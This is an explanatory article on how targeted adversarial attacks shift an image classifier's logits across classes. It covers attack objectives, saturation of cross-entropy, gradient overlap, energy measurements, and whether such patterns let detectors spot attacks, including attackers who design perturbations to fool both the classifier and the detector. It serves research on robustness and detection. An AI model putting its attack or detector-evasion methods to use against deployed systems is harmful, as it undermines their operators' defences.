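# How targeted adversarial attacks change a classifier's logits across many classes, and whether the changes reveal the attack

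## Logits, targeted attacks and two meanings of concentrated suppression

A targeted adversarial attack changes an input so that a classifier outputs a particular wrong class chosen by the attacker. In most of this research, the classifier is a neural network that sorts images. It gives every class a raw score, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest one. To make a photograph of a cat come out as a toaster, the attacker has to get the toaster logit above the cat logit, but changing the pixels can move all the other logits too. A network that sorts photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, produces 1,000 logits per image.

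Attacks of this kind are older than modern image recognition. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers showed in 2004 that small edits could fool the simple classifiers in spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found a general method that worked on neural networks. Defenders have since tried to detect attacks as well as withstand them. The logits are an obvious place to look for signs of an attack, since an attack must change them to change the classifier's prediction.

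### From logits to probabilities

A function with the name softmax turns the logit vector, the list of logits for all classes on one input, into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A classifier with four classes might give a photograph the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog, 2 for fox and 0 for toaster. The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1, 7.4 and 1, and they add up to 176.9. The probabilities are therefore about 83.9% for cat, 11.4% for dog, 4.2% for fox and 0.6% for toaster.

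Suppose two attackers both want the classifier to predict "toaster". Attack A raises only the toaster logit, by 8, while attack B lowers every other logit by 8 and leaves the toaster logit unchanged.

| Class | Logit before | Logit after A | Logit after B | Probability after A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 5 | 5 | −3 | 4.7% |
| dog | 3 | 3 | −5 | 0.6% |
| fox | 2 | 2 | −6 | 0.2% |
| toaster | 0 | 8 | 0 | 94.4% |

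The probabilities are identical because each of B's logits is A's corresponding logit minus 8. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and this factor cancels between the numerator and denominator.

"Suppressed" can therefore describe an absolute or a relative change. In absolute terms, attack A suppresses no class and attack B suppresses three. Relative to the winning class, both attacks lower cat, dog and fox by 8. Relative to the average logit, both lower them by only 2, and with 1,000 classes instead of four that figure would shrink to 0.008. Reports that an attack "suppresses the other classes" need to specify the reference point. The log-odds, the difference between the logits of two classes, avoid this ambiguity. Cat minus toaster goes from 5 to −3 under either attack. The log-odds also equal the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities,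 so they mean the same thing in any network.

A classifier's probabilities do not determine its raw logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) uses this freedom to compress language models. It subtracts the same vector from every row of the weights that produce the logits, which leaves the predictions unchanged. This works for any classifier whose last layer is linear, and the size of the shift in the logits depends on the input. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for every image, even though an attack lowers the cat logit in one and not in the other. A defender protecting one fixed network may still use its raw logits, since that network's peculiarities do not change. General statements about what attacks do are safer when they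 describe logits relative to one another.

In statistics, "logit" means the logarithm of p/(1 − p), as *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) points out. The cat's logit in the example is about 1.65 in this sense and 5 in the machine-learning sense.

### Attacks and their size limits

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) define a targeted adversarial example as an input close to the original that the classifier assigns the target label. An untargeted attack only has to produce some wrong label. Because the choice of target affects the difficulty, they test attacks that target a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. In the four-class example, dog's logit starts 2 below cat's and toaster's starts 5 below, so the log-odds must move further when the target is toaster.

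"Close" needs a numerical limit, because otherwise the attacker could replace the whole image with a picture of the target class. For a global perturbation, a small change spread over all or most pixels, the usual rule caps the change to each pixel. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value in the image by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers, sets that limit for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32-pixel images, and a limit of 4/255 for ImageNet. It uses limits from earlier work, which researchers chose so that no permitted change should alter an image's true label.

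Their ranking has a second limit for the CIFAR images, which caps the total (Euclidean) size of the change at 0.5 when each colour value runs from 0 to 1. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, each can move by about 2.3 steps out of 255. Within the same limit, the attacker can instead change fewer pixels by larger amounts.

Current work on detection uses perturbations of similar size. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) and *GraphRectify* (2026) both use 8/255, while Wan and Yang (2026) allow only 3/255 in *VoteAlign*. Smaller perturbations can also succeed. Carlini and Wagner made one ImageNet classifier misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of 1/255.

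In an adversarial patch attack, by contrast, the attacker may change pixels as much as they like, but only inside one small region, and the result is plainly visible. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced patches that an attacker can print and place anywhere in a scene without knowing the lighting, the camera angle or what else is in view. With a "toaster" sticker on the table, a classifier labelled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. Other localized attacks have a narrower effect, such as the printed eyeglass frames described by NIST that make a face-recognition system take the wearer for someone else.

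Attackers usually follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make the wrong answer more likely. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps in that direction and clips any pixel change that exceeds the limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point near the original image. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the literature often treats the two as one method. For example, *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) starts from the original image but calls its attack PGD. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that puts the target logit above every other logit, by a margin if the attacker wants one.

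Nearly all measurements of attacked logits come from laboratory experiments with methods like these. Criminals may use simpler methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimization. A logit pattern that reveals PGD may not appear in such images.

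### One label or many, one place or many

"Concentrated" is ambiguous, as "suppressed" is. It can describe how many labels the attack pushes down, or whether the parts of the image that push down different labels coincide.

Suppose a patch in the corner of the cat photograph lowers the logits of cat, dog and fox together. The suppression then affects several labels but comes from one region. In the untouched photograph, the ears might lower the logit for dog, the face the logit for fox and the fur the logit for toaster, so the suppression again affects several labels but comes from different regions. A faint perturbation of the whole image could, at least in principle, lower the cat logit alone. The suppression would then be concentrated on one label but spread across the image. In that case there is no overlap to measure, because comparing regions requires at least two suppressed labels.

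In *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, which presents the patch detector TaintRadar, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) write that "the regions suppressing each label" are "centralized" for malicious inputs and "scattered" for benign ones. "Centralized" describes where in the image these regions are, not how many labels are suppressed. According to the same passage, a patch usually leaves the original object in view, so it has to suppress "a large group of labels" as well as raise the target. Li and colleagues do not treat suppression alone as a sign of attack, since they say that benign objects suppress other labels too.

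The two questions also require different evidence. Measuring the spread over labels takes only the logit vector and a baseline to compare it with. A researcher can use the logits for the same image before the attack, but a defender never sees that image and has to use logits typical of the predicted class. Measuring the spread over the image requires tracing each logit back through the network to the regions that lower it. Even when an attack lowers hundreds of logits, the suppression could come from one region or fifty.

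Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, which complicates both meanings. Attack A in the table lowers no raw logit, but it lowers all the others relative to the winner, so the number of suppressed labels depends on whether we count raw or relative changes. The same choice affects which image regions appear to cause suppression. If one patch of pixels lowers all 1,000 logits equally, a map of raw suppression will show 1,000 completely overlapping regions, even though those pixels have no effect on the prediction.

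### Detection rates and the informed attacker

A detector's true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so either rate means little without the other. Hosseini and colleagues, for instance, report true positive rates at false positive rates of 1% and 5%.

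Wan and Yang's detector, a good result as of 2026, reads the internal features of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, rather than the logits. It flags 99.97% of successful untargeted attacks, with 27 false alarms among 100,000 normal images. An attack counts as successful only if the classifier labelled the image correctly before it and wrongly after it. Even so low a false positive rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, a million images contain 100 attacks. The detector would catch practically all of them but also raise about 270 false alarms, so nearly three alarms in four would be false. At a false positive rate of 1%, there would be about 10,000 false alarms for the same 100 attacks.

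Such figures also depend on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and tries to fool both the classifier and the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has no access to the trained detector. An informed attacker has perfect or limited knowledge of the detector and designs the attack with it in mind.

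An attacker can know every weight of a classifier and nothing about its defence. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of what attackers know, separates knowledge of the model, the data, the training and the defence. Wan and Yang test against roughly this attacker, who has the classifier's parameters but tries only to make it err; the detector scores the images afterwards. Their 99.97% rate was therefore measured against attacks that ignore the detector. The final tests in *GraphRectify* are harsher because the attacker's objective also rewards images that the detector labels clean. Hosseini and colleagues argue for the harsher test using a principle from cryptography, that a designer should assume the enemy knows the system.

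Researchers disagree about which sign, if any, reveals a targeted attack. Some think a single logit vector is enough, because an attack produces a combination of scores that benign images rarely produce. Others look at how the logits change under a disturbance such as added noise, which tends to push an attacked image back towards its true label. Li and colleagues look at where in the image the suppression comes from. Still others think an attacker need not leave any of these signs, a view that Hosseini and colleagues defend for patterns in the logits.

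## How the attacker's objective decides which logits move

A gradient-based attack such as PGD combines the logits into one number, the objective, and changes the pixels to improve it. The objective determines each class's "push", the rate at which the objective improves as that class's logit rises and the others stay fixed. Raising a logit with positive push or lowering one with negative push helps the attack, while changing a logit with zero push makes no difference.

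The attacker can change only the pixels, so how the logits move can differ from how the objective pushes them. A pixel change that lowers the cat logit, for example, will usually change the dog and fox logits too. The final pattern of logit changes therefore depends on both the objective and the features that the network's classes share.

### The push on each class

Developers usually train classifiers to minimize cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true label. A targeted attacker can minimize the same quantity with the target label t in place of the true one:

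L = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Only the target's probability appears in L, but the last term contains every logit. Katzir and Elovici (2019) show in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* that the derivative of L is pₜ − 1 with respect to the target's logit and pₖ with respect to the logit of any other class k. The attacker wants to lower L, so the signs reverse, and cross-entropy pushes the target's logit up by 1 − pₜ and every other logit down by its pₖ. The downward pushes add up to the upward one because the probabilities sum to 1.

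Suppose a network with five classes gives an image the logits (8, 3, 2, 1, 0), where class 1 is the true label and class 3 is the target. The target's upward push is 0.998, and about 99.2% of the equal downward push falls on the true label. Some steps later, the attack has changed the logits to (4, 3, 8, 1, 0). The total downward push is now about 39 times smaller, with about 70% of it on the true label and 26% on class 2. Class 2's share grew because the push on the true label shrank about 55-fold, while the push on class 2 stayed just under 0.007.

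| Objective | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 (target) | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy at (8, 3, 2, 1, 0) | −0.990 | −0.007 | +0.998 | −0.001 | −0.0003 |
| Cross-entropy at (4, 3, 8, 1, 0) | −0.018 | −0.007 | +0.026 | −0.001 | −0.0003 |
| Carlini-Wagner margin at (8, 3, 2, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Target logit alone | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Target logit minus 0.2 × true logit | −0.2 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

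Katzir and Elovici point out that a targeted attack uses the same gradient as training. It resembles retraining the network with shuffled labels, except that the pixels change and the weights stay fixed. When a network is very confident in the true label, it gives the target a probability near zero, so the upward push on the target's logit is near its maximum of 1. They use this to explain why defensive distillation, which makes a network extremely confident to shrink its gradients, stops some untargeted attacks but fails against simple targeted ones.

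The Carlini-Wagner attack works directly on the logits. Its objective is the largest competing logit minus the target logit, so the target logit gets a push of +1, the largest competing logit gets −1, and the others get 0. In the example, the downward push stays on class 1 until its logit falls to class 2's, then alternates between the two. The pushes stop once the target leads by a margin κ that the attacker sets. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 in their main attacks, so the search could stop when the target was barely ahead.

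They compared seven objectives on images of handwritten digits. With random targets, cross-entropy needed an average Euclidean distortion of 4.35 and the margin needed 3.47, and both succeeded every time. They attribute the difference to the gradient of cross-entropy, which they say is tiny near the original image and much larger near the adversarial one, so no fixed weight can balance it against the size of the perturbation. That description fits an objective that uses pₜ itself, whose derivative is pₜ(1 − pₜ), better than it fits −log pₜ, whose gradient is strongest at the start and fades at the end. A fixed weight is awkward for both objectives because the gradient changes during the attack.

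The simplest objective is to maximize the target logit alone. Its gradient is always 1 for the target logit and 0 for every other logit. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, revived this objective for transfer attacks, in which the attacker designs the image on one network, the surrogate, and uses it against another whose weights are unknown. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025) describes maximizing the target logit as the common approach in targeted attacks.

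Unlike cross-entropy and the margin, this objective also rewards raising all the logits equally, which doesn't change the prediction. An attacker may therefore find different perturbations for two networks that give identical probabilities for every image.

Some attackers suppress more labels on purpose. An early method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, picks pairs of pixels to change so that the target logit rises and the sum of all the others falls. In *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues start with the last objective in the table, which lowers the true label with a fifth of the weight it gives the target. After 150 of 200 steps, they pick ten other labels with high confidence and lower those too.

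Their reason is that a label suppressed in the surrogate network can still have high confidence in another network. They attacked a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, so that a ResNet-50 surrogate would classify it as a church, and the confidence for "bulbul" fell from 0.96 to zero. Inception v3 still gave "bulbul" a confidence of 0.87 for the same attacked image. Labels with high confidence in the surrogate also tended to have high confidence in other networks, both before and after an attack.

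The extra suppression seems to help only a little. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares several objectives on the same images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and four other networks as victims. On average, attacks succeeded 21.1% of the time with cross-entropy, 38.6% with the target logit alone and 40.9% with the high-confidence suppression. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the rates were 7.7% with the target logit alone and 8.2% with the suppression. These success rates do not show how the competing logits moved.

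### Why cross-entropy runs out of force

The 39-fold drop in the example is a mild case of saturation. With two classes, the target's probability depends on its lead over the other class, and a lead of 6 gives it a probability of 99.75%. At a lead of 20, the remaining push is about two billionths. With more classes, saturation takes a larger lead. If the target led each of 999 rivals by 6, its probability would be only 29%, and it would need a lead of 10 to reach 96%.

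In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) attacked 50 images on ResNet-50 and tracked the averages of the target logit, the two highest competing logits and the target's lead over its top 20 rivals. Under cross-entropy, the lead grew quickly and then levelled off at about 10. After that, the target and its rivals fell together, which cross-entropy does not penalize because the gap between them stayed the same. When the researchers maximized the target logit instead, both the logit and its lead kept growing.

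Weng and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, attribute the plateau to the vanishing gradient. That explanation seems incomplete for these attacks, because their basic step uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. A gradient 39 times smaller therefore produces the same step, unless the computer rounds it to zero. The step does change when the push is divided differently among the classes. Late in a cross-entropy attack, its direction depends mostly on the target's few closest rivals.

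Weng and colleagues propose remedies that change both the size of the push and how its downward part is divided among the competing classes. One divides all logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. For the logits (4, 3, 8, 1, 0), a temperature of 5 cuts the true label's share of the downward push from 70% to about 36% and gives classes 2, 4 and 5 about 29%, 19% and 16%. At very high temperatures, every competing class gets a nearly equal share. Another remedy divides the logits by the gap between the two highest. The rescaled gap is then always 1, which keeps the target's probability below 73.1% and the push above a quarter of its maximum size. Weng and colleagues also try an objective based on angles, which turns the network's internal features towards the target's weights regardless of length.

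The best choice varies by network. Weng, Luo and Li (2024) report in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* that a temperature of 5 suited ResNet-50 and 10 suited DenseNet-121, while VGG-16 did better with the gap between the top two logits. They attribute the differences to how widely each network's logits spread, and rescale each image's logits using both that spread and the top logit's lead over the average. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of transfer attacks, still lists the target-logit objective, run for about 300 steps, and the three remedies from 2023 among the main advanced objectives.

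The attacker's purpose strongly affects how far the target logit leads the others. A Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 is designed to find the smallest perturbation that works, and it can leave the target logit almost tied with the highest other logit. A transfer attack is designed to produce a large lead, because the other network will have different decision boundaries, and it may leave the target logit far above all the others.

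### How a push on one class moves the others

Logits that the objective does not directly raise or lower still change, because the network computes all its logits from the same internal features. In most classifiers, the last layer gives each class k a weight vector wₖ, and the logit is the inner product of wₖ with the feature vector φ, usually plus a constant. If a feature responds to fur, cat, dog and fox will all have a positive weight on it. An attack that weakens this feature to lower the cat logit also lowers the dog and fox logits.

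The same thing shows up at the level of pixels. Each logit has an input gradient, ∇zₖ, which lists how fast the logit rises as each pixel value rises. For a small perturbation δ, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, use the linear approximation

Δzₖ ≈ δ · ∇zₖ

If the attacker takes a plain gradient step of size η, with a push gⱼ on each class j, then δ is η Σⱼ gⱼ∇zⱼ. Substituting this gives

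Δzₖ ≈ η Σⱼ gⱼ (∇zⱼ · ∇zₖ)

The inner product in brackets measures the overlap between two classes' gradients. Class k moves whenever its gradient overlaps with those of the classes being pushed, even if its own push is zero. A class whose gradient overlaps with the target's tends to rise. If the attack pushes the true label down, classes whose gradients overlap with the true label's tend to fall. With sign steps, δ keeps only the sign of the combined gradient at each pixel, but a competing logit still moves according to its gradient's overlap with δ.

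This explains why Weng and colleagues saw the two highest competing logits rise with the target in the first few steps of a cross-entropy attack, even though cross-entropy pushes every competing class down. Maximizing the target logit also raised competing logits substantially over a long run, although that objective doesn't directly push them up or down. Both results make sense if the strongest competitors late in an attack are mostly classes that resemble the target. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues point out that when "bulbul" is the target, the other high-confidence labels may include birds such as "jay" and "jacamar", and lowering those can lower "bulbul" too. So when they add a gradient to lower the other labels, they keep only the part perpendicular to the main gradient.

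The linear approximation works for small perturbations but can fail badly for large ones. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from original images to their adversarial versions, using 1,000 test images from each of two collections, and found that the target logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Shafahi and colleagues used the approximation to predict what share of images would survive an attack. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images, they predicted 55.0% and measured 55.6% to 56.2%, depending on the objective. For handwritten digits, where they allowed much larger perturbations, they predicted 56.7% and measured about 95%. Both tests concern the target logit or the final prediction, so they only indirectly support the predicted movement of all the other logits.

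Shafahi and colleagues also found that training on attacked images slightly aligns the gradients of different classes. In the extreme case they describe, an attacker cannot lower the true class's logit without also lowering the rival's. Under the same attack objective, the logits of a network trained this way should move together somewhat more than those of an ordinary network.

### The best direction in feature space

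Suppose the attacker could change the feature vector directly. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, prove that the best move for overturning the true label then lies along wₜ − w_true, the target's weight vector minus the true label's. The log-odds between the two classes depend only on that direction. Any movement at right angles to it uses up part of the attacker's allowance without changing the log-odds, so the attacker can drop it. (The proof assumes that dropping it never breaks the size limit, which holds for a limit on Euclidean length.)

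If the features move by α(wₜ − w_true), each logit changes by

Δzₖ = α wₖ · (wₜ − w_true)

A competing class's logit rises if its weights are more similar to the target class's weights than to the true class's, and falls if they are less similar.

Suppose an idealized classifier has ten classes whose weight vectors all have length 1 and point as far apart as possible, so that the inner product of any two is −1/9. An attack along wₜ − w_true raises the target logit by α × 10/9 and lowers the true logit by the same amount, which is 5 when α = 4.5. The other eight logits don't change, because each class's inner products with wₜ and w_true cancel, so the attack suppresses only the true label.

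If the attacker's objective contains only the target logit, the features move along wₜ. To shift the log-odds between target and true label by the same 10, the attacker has to raise the target logit by 9, and the other nine logits each fall by 1 even though none of them is in the objective. The features also have to move about 34% further.

Real classes are not evenly spaced. Suppose one of the eight bystanders resembles the target, so that their weight vectors have an inner product of 0.8, while the bystander's relation to the true label stays the same. The table shows how the logits change under each attack.

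| Class | Features move along wₜ − w_true | Features move along wₜ |
|---|---|---|
| Target | +5 | +9 |
| True label | −5 | −1 |
| Class resembling the target | +4.1 | +7.2 |
| Each of the other seven | 0 | −1 |

The lookalike's logit now rises nearly as much as the target's. If the lookalike had resembled the true label to the same degree instead, its logit would have fallen by 4.1 under the attack along wₜ − w_true. These calculations are illustrative, but they show that the number of suppressed labels depends on how the trained network arranges its classes, so the same attack method can suppress one label on one network and many on another.

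The result is also limited because Roth and colleagues optimize the target against the true label only. In the table, the target gains just 0.9 on its lookalike when the features move along wₜ − w_true. If the lookalike's logit started more than 0.9 above the target's, the attack could beat the true label and still produce the lookalike instead of the target. The Carlini-Wagner margin handles this by pushing down the lookalike's logit once it becomes the highest other than the target's. Cross-entropy shifts its downward push to the lookalike gradually, as the lookalike's probability grows.

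The attacker can only approximate the ideal direction because the attacker works with pixels. A cross-entropy attack starts close to that direction. According to Weng and colleagues, it moves the features along a sum of the differences wₜ − wₖ, each weighted by pₖ, and *S⁴ST* (2024) gives an equivalent formula. When the true label holds nearly all the probability, as at (8, 3, 2, 1, 0), that sum is almost exactly wₜ − w_true. The gradient then has to pass back through the rest of the network to the pixels, and the pixel change has to pass forward again, which can alter the direction. Roth and colleagues found that as they scaled up a perturbation, the features moved along wₜ − w_true at a nearly constant rate over the range that mattered. They use this direction in a noise test for attacks, but they treat the network between pixels and features as a black box and do not explain why such directions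 exist.

### The cheapest change to all the logits

Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, put the pixels back into the calculation and consider every logit at once. They stack the input gradients into a matrix J with one row per logit, so that a perturbation δ changes the logits by approximately Jδ. Suppose the attacker wants the logits to change by a particular list of amounts, d. The smallest perturbation that achieves this has a squared Euclidean length of

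dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d

The matrix JJᵀ contains the overlaps between the gradients of every pair of classes. Logit changes that follow these overlaps require a smaller input perturbation than changes that go against them.

If two logits have gradients of length 1 with an overlap of 0.8, the smallest perturbation that raises the first logit by 1 has length 1 and also raises the second by 0.8. Raising the first by 1 while holding the second still requires a perturbation of length 1.67. An attacker can therefore prevent spillover, at least while the linear approximation holds, but only with a larger perturbation.

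Tondi and colleagues then search for the d that puts the target ahead with the smallest change to the input. The nearest winning logit vector in Euclidean distance may require a larger input change than one further away. Their solution assigns each rival a downward push of zero or more and gives the target an upward push equal to the sum of those pushes. By a standard property of such problems, only rivals that finish level with the target can have a push above zero. Under the linear approximation, the smallest successful attack pushes down only the classes that would otherwise still beat the target. Any other rival's logit moves only as a side effect.

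This helps explain why the Carlini-Wagner attack does so well with only two logits at a time. Tondi and colleagues call that approach close to optimal for ordinary classifiers, which have one logit per class, and their own attack performed about as well on them with much less computing time. The two-logit approach falls short on networks that give each class a code word spread over many outputs, or that decide separately whether each of several labels applies to an image. On a task of the second kind, Tondi and colleagues' attack could set up to 10 of 20 labels as the attacker wished. The target itself then requires many outputs to change, so a wide spread of changes is no longer a by-product of shared features.

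## What measurements show across all classes

In theory, a targeted attack could lower only the true label's logit, nearly every logit, or none. Measurements on trained networks seem to conflict. On CIFAR-10, the true label's logit fell and most others barely moved. On ImageNet, the average logit usually rose, and on handwritten digits, the logits fell overall. Some of these measurements come from untargeted attacks, which can move the logits quite differently from targeted ones.

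### The true label and the average logit

*Advancing Adversarial Robustness Through Adversarial Logit Update* (Xuan, Zhu and Li, 2024) reports that the true label's logit fell more than any other in 99.69% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Logits changed only marginally for classes other than the true one and the wrong one the classifier chose. The paper counts an attack as successful if it produces any wrong label, so the figure isn't specific to targeted attacks.

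The figure describes only which logit fell furthest, so adding the same constant to all ten logits after the attack would not affect it. It would change the size of each logit's shift, so the claim that the other logits changed only marginally depends on a reference point.

The true label's logit can fall while the winning label's rises, or it can fall so far that another label wins without its own logit rising. Xuan and colleagues say the true label's logit rarely holds steady or rises while another overtakes it. They attribute the usual fall to attacks searching greedily for a perturbation, and say an attacker can avoid it, but only with more computation and a lower success rate.

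Another of their experiments supports the ranking. They trained a filter to remove perturbations from CIFAR-10 images, then attacked images with 20 steps of PGD. After filtering, the true class had the highest logit only 18% of the time. When they instead chose the class whose logit rose most after filtering, accuracy was 70%. That makes sense if the attack had lowered the true class's logit more than the others.

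*Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports that an untargeted PGD attack raised the average of all 1,000 ImageNet logits in most cases. The attack ran for ten steps on each of the 50,000 validation images and could change each colour value by up to 16/255, four times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet.

Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, found the opposite on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small convolutional network to 99.65% accuracy and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), BIM and DeepFool. FGSM takes one large step, BIM takes many small ones, and DeepFool, which is untargeted, moves the image towards the nearest decision boundary until the label changes. When the network misclassified an attacked image,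 the average, highest and lowest logits all tended to be lower than for correctly classified digits. The highest logit averaged 16.5 for correctly classified digits, 10.8 after BIM, 8.8 after FGSM and 3.4 after DeepFool.

Aigrain and Detyniecki suggest that an attack can lower the other logits more easily than it can raise the target's. Their averages do not establish this, because the highest logit belongs to a different class after the attack. For example, if the true class starts at 16.5 and the target rises from −5 to finish highest at 10.8, the highest logit falls by 5.7 even though the target's logit rises by 15.8. Testing the explanation would require tracking each class's logit separately.

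The network also produced low logits on unattacked images, including random noise, photographs from CIFAR-10, and digits it misread because a black square covered part of them. In this network, low logits were a sign of an unfamiliar or difficult image, not specifically of an attack.

### Why the averages move in opposite directions

The number of classes explains part of the disagreement. Suppose an attack lowers the true label's logit by 10, raises the winning class's by 8 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average logit falls by 0.2 with ten classes but by only 0.002 with 1,000. On ImageNet, the average mostly reflects the 998 classes that are neither the true label nor the winner. If each of those classes' logits rose by 0.1, the average would rise by about 0.1 even though the true label's logit had fallen by 10. The ImageNet result is therefore compatible with the CIFAR-10 result.

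Training may explain more of it. In a network whose last layer is linear, the average logit depends on the average of the classes' weight vectors. The gradients of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits add up to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves that average vector at its random starting value, or shrinks it towards zero if the developer also penalizes large weights. Aigrain and Detyniecki trained with RMSprop, which rescales the update to each weight separately and can therefore move the average vector without improving the predictions. The same attack could thus move the average logit in opposite directions in two equally accurate networks.

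The attacks also differ in when they stop. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so the new label's logit only has to slightly exceed the true label's. PGD with an untargeted cross-entropy objective continues after the label changes. The gradient of its loss with respect to the true label's logit is −(1 − p_true), and for each wrong label's logit, it is that label's probability. Once a wrong label holds nearly all the probability, the gradients for the true label and that wrong label are close to −1 and +1, their maximum size. In a targeted cross-entropy attack, the gradient instead shrinks toward zero as the target's probability approaches 1.

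### Energy under targeted and untargeted attacks

Some researchers summarize the logit vector with its energy, defined as

E = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The name comes from physics, where low-energy states are more probable. The same formula turns a classifier into a rough model in which low-energy images are more probable.

Energy depends mostly on the highest logit. Its negative exceeds the highest logit by at most the natural logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. Energy also changes when every logit moves by the same amount. The cat photograph with logits 5, 3, 2 and 0 has an energy of −5.18. Raising only the toaster logit by 8 lowers the energy to −8.06. Lowering the other three logits by 8 instead produces the same probabilities but raises the energy to −0.06.

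*Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) compared many attacks on one network, so differences in training cannot explain the results. The network, a WideResNet-28-10, had 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and had not been trained to resist attacks. Most of the attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255, while the Carlini-Wagner attack was limited by the Euclidean size of its change. The table gives some of the results.

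| Attack | Targeted? | Energy | True label's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | No | Falls sharply | Falls |
| PGD with KL divergence | No | Falls | Falls on most images, rises on some |
| APGD-T | Yes | Rises | Falls |
| Square | No | Overlaps with clean images | Overlaps with clean images |
| Carlini-Wagner | No | Overlaps with clean images | Overlaps with clean images |
| Carlini-Wagner | Yes | Overlaps with clean images | Falls on most images |

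KL divergence here measures how far the probabilities have moved from those of the original image. APGD-T is a targeted version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and Square is a random search that does not use gradients.

Mirza and colleagues explain the contrast between untargeted and targeted attacks by the objective each one optimizes. Cross-entropy equals the negative energy minus the label's logit. An untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy for the true label, which favors low energy, while a targeted attack lowers it for the target label, which favors high energy. This explanation is incomplete, because a targeted attack can also lower the cross-entropy by raising the target logit, and a higher target logit lowers the energy. Once the target logit leads the others by a wide margin, these two effects on the cross-entropy nearly cancel.

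Energy depends mostly on the highest logit and rises when that logit falls, so a clear rise means that the target won with a lower logit than the true label had before the attack. The target's logit may still have risen a lot from a low starting point. The same explanation could apply to the falling maximum logits on MNIST.

Beadini and Masi (2023) linked stronger untargeted attacks with lower energy in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*. Mirza and colleagues later found that energy fell as they gave PGD more steps, and that on CIFAR-10 it changed less in deeper networks. On CIFAR-100, the energy approached −50 in residual networks of three depths. With 100 classes, an energy of −50 requires the largest logit to be at least 45.

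The targeted Carlini-Wagner attack produced a subtler change. An attacker can close the gap between the target and its strongest rival by raising the target's logit or lowering the rival's. Mirza and colleagues conclude that the attack mainly lowered the rival, usually the true label. But if the true label's logit falls a long way and the energy hardly changes, another logit must have risen to offset the fall, so the attack probably also raised the target's logit.

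A follow-up by Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025), *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, extends the comparison to ImageNet and to ten attacks, including one that uses an image-generating diffusion model. The shift in energy again depended on the attack, so we can't expect adversarial attacks in general to change it in one direction.

### Whether the image or the perturbation shapes the logits

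Averages and energy reduce the logit vector to one number. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) compared whole vectors instead. They ran an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two through VGG19, an ImageNet network. They calculated how strongly the logits for the sum correlated with those for the image alone and for the perturbation alone. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and adding a constant to every logit does not change it.

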